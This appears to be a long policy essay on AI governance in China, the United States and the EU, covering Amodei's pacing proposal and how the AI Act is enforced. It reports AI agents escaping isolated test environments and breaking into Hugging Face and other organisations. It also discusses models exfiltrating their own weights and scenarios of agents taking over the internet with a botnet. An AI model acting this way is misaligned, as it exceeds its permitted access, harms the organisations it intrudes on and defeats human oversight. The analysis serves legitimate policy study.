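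The dispute is hard to settle from documents because the two aims overlap in practice and official vocabulary is a poor guide to what a laboratory is building. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research by presenting it as part of AI Plus. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, described its work in terms of adoption targets, though an American laboratory would probably have called it self-improvement. The institute's system fed records of its own activity back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

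### What the heads of Chinese laboratories say

Developers are more direct than officials. In January, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, held the AGI-Next summit, where senior figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). In July, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", which would work on AI that can improve itself. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

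Several Chinese researchers expect AI to advance by a slower, more physical route than their American counterparts do. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, described a loop in which a model predicts what will happen in the world, acts through a robot, and learns from the result. Wu Yongming of Alibaba argues that AI cannot surpass its training by studying only what humans have written. A loop that runs through robots and factories would take longer to complete, which might give regulators more time. But Chinese companies are also working on the quicker route through software. MiniMax, which its peers regard as a commercial company with little interest in AGI, said in February that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code.

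Some of this is salesmanship, since Zhang Peng was speaking shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. Tang's remarks to his own staff are somewhat better evidence. He tied them to a promise of billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research into how models reach their decisions.

The laboratories' aims are in some tension with Yang's view that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness or will of its own. That view offers only limited reassurance, because a tool without a will can still do great damage if it pursues the wrong goal effectively. Zhong's commentary retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that has no malice but uses up the planet's resources in pursuit of its only goal, making paper clips.

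### The grounds for confidence in state control

China's government has a long record of controlling companies and online content. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese developers also train their chatbots to follow the Party's positions. According to Lu, while Chinese models lagged, officials thought regulating applications was enough and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern.

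Evidence about advanced models is much thinner, and some of it counts against the leadership's case. Zhong observed that an AI may act unsafely even if everything it says is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds of small steps in a way nobody foresaw. This is a fundamental objection to relying on censors, who check sentences. Qing wrote that traditional assessments cannot easily predict what the most advanced agents will be able to do. Moonshot opened an internal inquiry after researchers obtained dangerous weapons information from two of its Kimi models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un model chinez de IA a oferit instrucțiuni pentru arme biologice*.

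China has had no known incident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, but this does not show that control works. Qian told the Wall Street Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. Some Chinese engineers regard an AI apocalypse as a first-world problem for the same reason. If they are right, they can infer little from their experience so far about the models Tang wants to build.

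A defender of the official view could reply that power over companies matters most in an emergency. Someone has to be able to order a laboratory to stop, and Beijing can do that faster than Brussels or Washington. This is an advantage, provided that officials know when to give the order. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank with ties to the intelligence services, admits that technology is advancing faster than institutions. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he proposes stronger central Party leadership and an AI-based national network to detect threats in real time. Such a network might detect a cyberattack in progress, but it would not reveal a hidden flaw in an unreleased model.

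Gao Wen, who sits on the state's advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, and that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. His rule would leave most of the industry unrestricted. To apply it, though, a regulator must be able to tell when a model's goals have changed, and a self-training model could change its goals along with its skills. Zhang at least addresses this gap in the *People's Daily*. He calls for adversarial testing, better detection of abnormal behaviour, and audit trails and human backup for high-risk systems, and describes all of these as work China still has to do.

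Other Chinese scientists are more worried. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped draft a joint statement with Western colleagues in London in April. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement's central warning that groups with limited skills could command some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. Zeng Yi doubts the technical basis for control. In People's Daily (2026), he said that training a model on people's feedback, the usual way of giving it human values, will probably fail for superintelligent AI. He would rather slow down a little and lay firm foundations for safety. Like Zeng, Xi and Qing want international cooperation, but neither has taken up his proposal to slow down.

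## The argument that China's progress limits how far others can slow down

Since Beijing shows no sign of slowing down, many Americans argue that the United States and its allies cannot slow down much either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic uses this argument to limit the slowdown he wants. The White House uses it mostly as a reason not to slow down at all. Critics of both reply that nobody has said how large a lead over China would be enough, so the argument could postpone regulation forever.

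### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that two developments over the summer changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI systems began to speed up the development of their own successors, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he saw little sense in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

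Pacing, as he defines it, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would check that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its models and training processes, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
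2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

China limits how far the companies can go in the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if they slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, and "associated" could cover anything from a state-run laboratory to a private company that follows official priorities.

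Suppose the American lead is eight months of progress at the current speed. If American companies work at half speed for a year, they make six months of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, and the lead falls to two months. After 16 months it is gone. To delay dangerous models by a year without falling behind, the Americans would need a lead of at least a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six or seven months. That is too short for the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

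According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against smuggling and the remote use of overseas data centres, protecting models from theft, and stopping unauthorised distillation. He thinks these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years and make room to negotiate limits with Beijing. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that America's main task was to avoid wasting its advantage.

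The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Frontier models are becoming dangerous faster than safety work is improving, and more time would reduce the danger. (Empirical)
2. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers will carry on at about their present speed. (Empirical)
3. If the Americans slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers will therefore overtake them. (Follows from 2)
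4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of moving faster. (Partly empirical, partly a value judgement)
5. Export controls and action against distillation can widen the lead. (Empirical)
6. Democracies should therefore slow down by less than their lead, and work to widen it. (Conclusion)

If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese developers probably would too, because they learn from American models and copy methods that those laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. If so, Amodei's limit still exists but leaves more room to slow down than the arithmetic suggests.

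Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger more than demonstrated it. Drones also require minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not supply. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China could control its own. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei treats the two as alternatives. But it matters which is more likely, because winning the race protects Americans much less if the main danger is that nobody can control these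 systems.

Amodei has since made clear that he does not want to wait for a bigger lead before regulating. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed American legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to the commentator thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also argues that America's advantage is already big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

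### The White House's version

The Trump administration shares Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead but mostly rejects his remedy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called winning the race a national security and economic imperative (GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). Trump has said more than once that "whoever wins AI wins". Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump said that efforts to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China surpass the United States (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)).

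The administration accepts some safety measures. On 29 September Trump unveiled an accord that Amodei and five other technology executives signed. It asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No court can enforce the accord, although its measures could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

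By November Trump had softened somewhat. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest statement of the administration's reasoning, as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times. Bessent said the United States was ahead and must stay ahead, and that its frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous foreign models, which he said were mostly Chinese.

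This argument differs from Amodei's at the first step and therefore at the last:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage. (Empirical)
2. China is close enough to take the lead if the United States slows down. (Empirical)
3. The best protection against attacks that use foreign models is an American model that is more capable. (Empirical)
4. Losing the lead would cost more than the accidents that strict rules might prevent. (Partly empirical, partly a value judgement)
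5. The United States should therefore accept safety rules only where they do not endanger its lead. (Conclusion)

The third premise is somewhat persuasive when applied to deliberate attacks, as is the similar Chinese case for matching Mythos. But Bessent was wrong to claim that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". Over the summer, American developers' own agents broke into Hugging Face and several other organisations, and a lead over China does not protect against accidents in the leader's own laboratories. Hugging Face then investigated its break-in with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

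The administration has also done less than Amodei wants to keep China behind. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that Trump had kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a less advanced one. He had not sanctioned companies that distilled American models or cracked down hard on smuggling through Southeast Asia. Part of the reason is that China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Amodei's plan depends on a wider lead to allow for the slowdown, and Washington may not be willing to risk that retaliation to widen it.

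### The missing stopping point

Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, addresses both versions of the argument in a December 2026 essay. Several people told Qian on a trip to Washington that the United States needed stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay says the lead should be "as large as possible" but does not give a figure either.

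Qian thinks this is more a psychological problem than a technical one. American models have stayed ahead in evaluation after evaluation, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. They point to talent, data and electricity, which Qian thinks matter little to the frontier within the period of a slowdown, or to Chinese successes in using AI. They often mistake the targets in a Chinese policy document for achievements. A better lead on benchmarks would not calm people whose worry never came from the benchmarks. Qian's reasoning runs roughly like this:

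1. Opponents of early regulation say the United States should get further ahead of China first. (Empirical)
2. They have not said how large a lead would be enough. (Empirical)
3. Their sense of the lead depends on impressions of Chinese strength in many fields, so it can stay gloomy even while the measured lead holds. (Empirical)
4. If nobody has defined a condition, nobody can show that the country has met it. (Logical)
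5. "Get ahead first" can therefore defer regulation indefinitely. (Conclusion)

The history of the argument supports Qian. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces technology companies' use of it back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen later used it against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. The technology had changed enormously by then, but the advice to regulators was much the same. Some of the argument's proponents were surely sincere, and Chinese companies did become serious competitors. Still, if the argument supports the same policy whether China is far behind or close, it does not really depend on the size of the gap.

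Defenders of the lead can reply that no single figure would be safe. The United States cannot see everything in Chinese laboratories, a new method could quickly erase a lead of several months, and a government that announced how much lead it needed would be telling its rival what to aim for. These are good reasons to add a margin of safety, and perhaps to keep the number secret, but they don't justify having no number. A government could choose one by deciding how many months of extra testing the models need, estimating how far China would slow down in response, and adding a margin for error.

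Another option is to tie regulation to danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead to gain time, much as Amodei does. But if pacing becomes necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and past those thresholds push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work. Regulators could then test whether a model had crossed a threshold. A worried administration could still refuse to act if one had, but it would have to do so openly.

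Qian's objection weakens the White House's version of the argument more than Amodei's. The administration would accept only rules that do not endanger its lead, and without a figure for that lead, it can claim that almost any strict rule endangers it. Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules now and has already let evaluators into Anthropic, but people who want neither can still cite his phrase "as large as possible".

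### The Chinese reply

Beijing answered Amodei within two days. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The next day *China Daily* described Altman's and Musk's support for his call as a "coordinated play" to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the arrangement to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan (2026) observed in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that this treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Trump attacked the slowdown campaign the same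 day.

Without the insults, the reply is a serious argument:

1. American companies drew up the slowdown without China. (Empirical)
2. The same plan would deny China chips and widen the American lead. (Empirical)
3. The companies proposing it compete with Chinese developers and would profit. (Empirical)
4. A global safety regime cannot work without China, and China will not join one that keeps it behind. (Empirical)
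5. The slowdown would therefore protect American dominance without making the world safe. (Conclusion)

Amodei grants the second premise and also says global pacing will need China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a *Global Times* report. The two positions can be consistent, since countries often build up strength before they negotiate. But Amodei is asking Beijing to trust a partner that is trying to weaken it in the meantime. Some Americans also suspect the companies' motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the familiar objection that strict rules favour market leaders.

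A model of the race gives the Chinese side some further support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader and a laggard each decide whether to pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, which Amodei fears, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. This suggests that showing Beijing evidence about accidents could do more for a slowdown than export controls. The model also implies that the winner-take-all talk common in the White House makes agreement harder. These results come from a simplified contest between two players, so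 they are suggestive at best.

The reply is weakest on safety. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* called for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. But the newspaper did not offer a slowdown by China, and China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its companies. A Chinese official could argue that the country behind should not have to slow down first, while the Americans argue that the country ahead cannot safely stop. If both arguments are right, nobody will slow down.

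Some Chinese developers reason as their American rivals do. In September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that other companies' models would keep developing even if he stopped working. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Each side's fear of the other's lead gives it a reason to keep going. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) therefore recommends that Washington seek a mutual deal, backed by the threat of throttling, because China will not accept permanent second place.

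### Where European rules enter the argument

Critics of the AI Act apply to Europe the argument Zuckerberg made in 2018 that strict rules hold back the companies that obey them while Chinese rivals gain ground. By Amodei's reasoning, Europe is in a worse position than the United States because it has no lead of its own that would give it room to slow down. If the rules slow down Mistral, it falls further behind, and if they slow down American laboratories, they shrink a lead on which Europe's security also partly depends.

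Defenders of the Act answer that it binds both Chinese and American companies selling in the EU, whereas Amodei's proposed law targets American frontier companies. Careful developers should therefore not lose customers within the EU to Chinese rivals that skip the tests, if the AI Office can enforce the rules against Chinese and American companies alike.

This answers the critics on competition for European customers, but only partly on the race for capabilities, because a Chinese laboratory can train its best model for customers at home and never sell it in Europe. The critics also assume, often without saying so, that the Act slows down development. But a company can spend a few more weeks testing a finished model before its European release while it trains the next one. ChinaTalk even argues that holding back new models would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers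 would have fewer of them to learn from. That would require a worldwide delay. If a company withholds a model only from Europe, Europeans wait for it while Chinese developers can still distill it through customers elsewhere.

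## What EU law requires of frontier developers and how it is being enforced

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to look for dangers, reduce them, report accidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to do so. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may train the next one, so whether it slows anyone down depends on how demanding these duties are in practice and how well the Commission can enforce them.

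### Which models the strictest rules cover

The rules for models apply to "providers", the companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market under their own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most powerful models.

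A model can enter that class in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text on classification. The Act presumes that a model's capabilities are high enough if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation but has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

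Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* sets out. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so notification usually comes before training ends. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must meet the stricter duties in the meantime. It generally cannot argue that its safety filters have removed the risk, because the classification concerns what the model could do without them.

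### Estimating training compute

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how providers can estimate training compute from either the model's design or the hardware. A model from Blue Heron, the invented developer in Hangzhou, can illustrate both methods.

Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters and Blue Heron trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

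6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

The hardware method should give about the same answer. If Blue Heron uses 10,000 chips that each run at 40% of their maximum 10^15 operations a second, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second. After 52 days, it has performed about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, well over the threshold.

A model half that size, trained on the same data, would need 9 × 10^24 operations and fall just short of the threshold. But according to the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions, providers also have to count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If Blue Heron had used a 300-billion-parameter model to write two trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that would add 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The total would be 1.02 × 10^25,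 and Blue Heron would have to notify the Commission.

Providers do not have to count the computation used to train the model that generated their data. A developer that distills a much stronger model can therefore gain some of its ability while the official figure stays low. Efficient design also keeps the figure low. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1, the model that sent American technology shares down in January 2025, on top of V3. The presumption would probably not have covered either model, so the Commission would have had to designate them.

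The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. A lower threshold would cover models that are more efficient, but also many that pose no unusual danger, giving a small office more to supervise. Designating individual models is more precise, but someone first has to test each one and show that it is as capable as the leading models.

### The four duties

Article 55 sets out the additional duties for models with systemic risk. They run as follows in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text:

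1. *Evaluation.* The provider tests the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous, and the provider has to document the results.
2. *Risk reduction.* The provider assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
3. *Incident reporting.* The provider tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, it also informs national authorities.
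4. *Cybersecurity.* The provider protects the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission also reads the duty to report serious incidents broadly, to include major security breaches related to the model, even one in which the model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

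These duties are open-ended. The Act gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. The provider does most of the testing itself and, if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, can release the model without the AI Office's permission, unlike a drug company, which needs approval to sell a medicine. A careful company may already do nearly everything the Act requires, so the law should matter most for less careful companies.

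### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific steps. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

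Under the safety chapter, companies write a framework that defines levels of risk and what they will do at each level. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. The chapter also sets deadlines for initial incident reports: two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days after a death.

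*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no large Chinese developer, and there is no clear public evidence that one has joined since.

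Signing the Code has practical advantages. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But for a Chinese developer with few European customers, these advantages probably don't outweigh the trouble of reporting to a foreign regulator.

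### Dates, older models and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Other parts of the Act start later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models placed on the market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
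| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models that were already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring |
| August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The transition period for older models can also cover versions released later. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model. If Blue Heron had put a model on the EU market in July 2025 and then improved it greatly with further training, a version released under a new name in December 2026 could still be exempt until August 2027. Outsiders cannot easily tell which releases are exempt, because companies rarely say which pre-training run a product comes from.

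The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the dates on which the rules for high-risk AI systems apply. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before enforcement began. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. That warning is sound for frontier models, because the Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over their providers.

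Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus introduced new prohibited categories and expanded the AI Office's role. The office now supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. One authority can therefore examine both a model and its maker's products, but Christoph points out that the extra work worsens a staff shortage.

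### From a letter to a fine

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. Those powers usually build on one another:

1. *A request for information.* The Commission demands documents or answers that it needs to judge whether a provider is complying.
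2. *An evaluation of the model.* If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
3. *Required measures.* Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If a provider offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
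4. *A fine.* The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules or for obstructing any of the earlier steps. It first has to send its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply.

Press reports differ on the maximum fine because the Act sets several. The often-quoted 7% of worldwide turnover applies to prohibited practices, such as some forms of social scoring. For providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 has no lower maximum for withholding information, although Christoph gives one of 1%.

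At 3% of sales, a company with sales of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. For a start-up with sales of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million ceiling applies, equal to 15% of its sales. Either fine would hurt, but a wealthy developer might decide that a few months' lead in a new market was worth more. The power to withdraw a model is a stronger threat to such a company, though using it would also cut off European customers.

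### The summer incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by Claude. KultureGeek reports that a mistake by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had given Claude real internet access during an exercise that should have been simulated.

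Anthropic's model went through an opening that people had left by accident, which fits the view of Juhan Lepassaar, the head of ENISA, that careless set-up causes most of these incidents. The OpenAI case is harder to explain that way because its models got past a barrier. Both incidents matter for the duties on risk reduction, because a company's assessment should cover mistakes in its own laboratory and at its contractors.

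Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies did so before the Commission's enforcement powers began, which is modest evidence that the duties, or at least the prospect of enforcement, already influenced them. Both had also signed the Code.

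### The first requests and the planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents model providers and saw the process first-hand.

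The requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mondaq reports that these were companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. The AI Office asked them about copyright and data. Only a separate set of requests, on safety and security, concerned large-scale danger, and it went to the developers of the most advanced models, about ten companies according to Virkkunen. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

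The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October she convened the Scientific Panel to discuss the loss-of-control incidents, and named Google DeepMind and Meta as well as OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations involved.

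Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November.

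Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and fined nobody under the rules for general-purpose models. It is unclear from the reported plan why OpenAI and Anthropic would face proceedings before Google, whose Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

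Formal proceedings can take years. The Commission opened a case against the platform X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. A frontier developer may release several new models in that time. But a company under investigation has reason to improve its testing before the case ends, and the Commission could make the company's promises binding without first imposing a fine.

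### Whether the Act covers models under test

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The legal definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their market release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On this reading, an unreleased model has no legal provider, so nobody has a duty under the Act to assess its risks.

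Some supporters of strict regulation read the text the same way. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, complain that current rules do not cover research, testing or development and leave Europeans "unprotected". They want to close this gap, which they think the EU widened by shelving separate rules on liability for harm caused by AI.

The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply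 once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This argument looks weak on the text of the Act. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model in the course of business, and a developer whose model breaks into someone else's server has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2 does make an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that means a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly fits an accidental escape. The argument also has a practical weakness, because if the duties begin only when a model escapes, the Act does not require a company to prevent the escape.

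The Commission has better arguments that the Act applies to models before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, so at least one part of the Act clearly applies before release. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts models that companies use purely internally, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. Judges can use this text to interpret the articles, but it cannot override them.

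The rule about pre-training may matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in the EU. If an agent in one of the incidents ran on a version of one of these models, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and that its provider already had to control the risks of developing it further. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether that theory fits depends on technical details of the models involved, which are not public but which the Commission can demand.

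The companies' reading is stronger for an entirely new model that they have not yet sold. The Commission considers some internal use to be placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers in the EU. It is much less clear that this covers a model used only to help design its successor.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively settle whether the Act covers internal testing, and it is slow. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion over its shopping service in 2017, and the final judgment came in 2024. If legislators want internal testing covered, they would do better to amend the Act than to wait for a judgment.

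### Military use, staff and access

Article 2 also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National governments wanted this because the EU treaties leave national security to them. If Mistral sold one model to both banks and the French army, it would have to meet the Act's duties for that model because of the commercial sales, but the AI Office would not supervise the army's use of it. The Act therefore offers no protection against AI-driven weapons, which are among Amodei's main reasons for fearing a Chinese lead.

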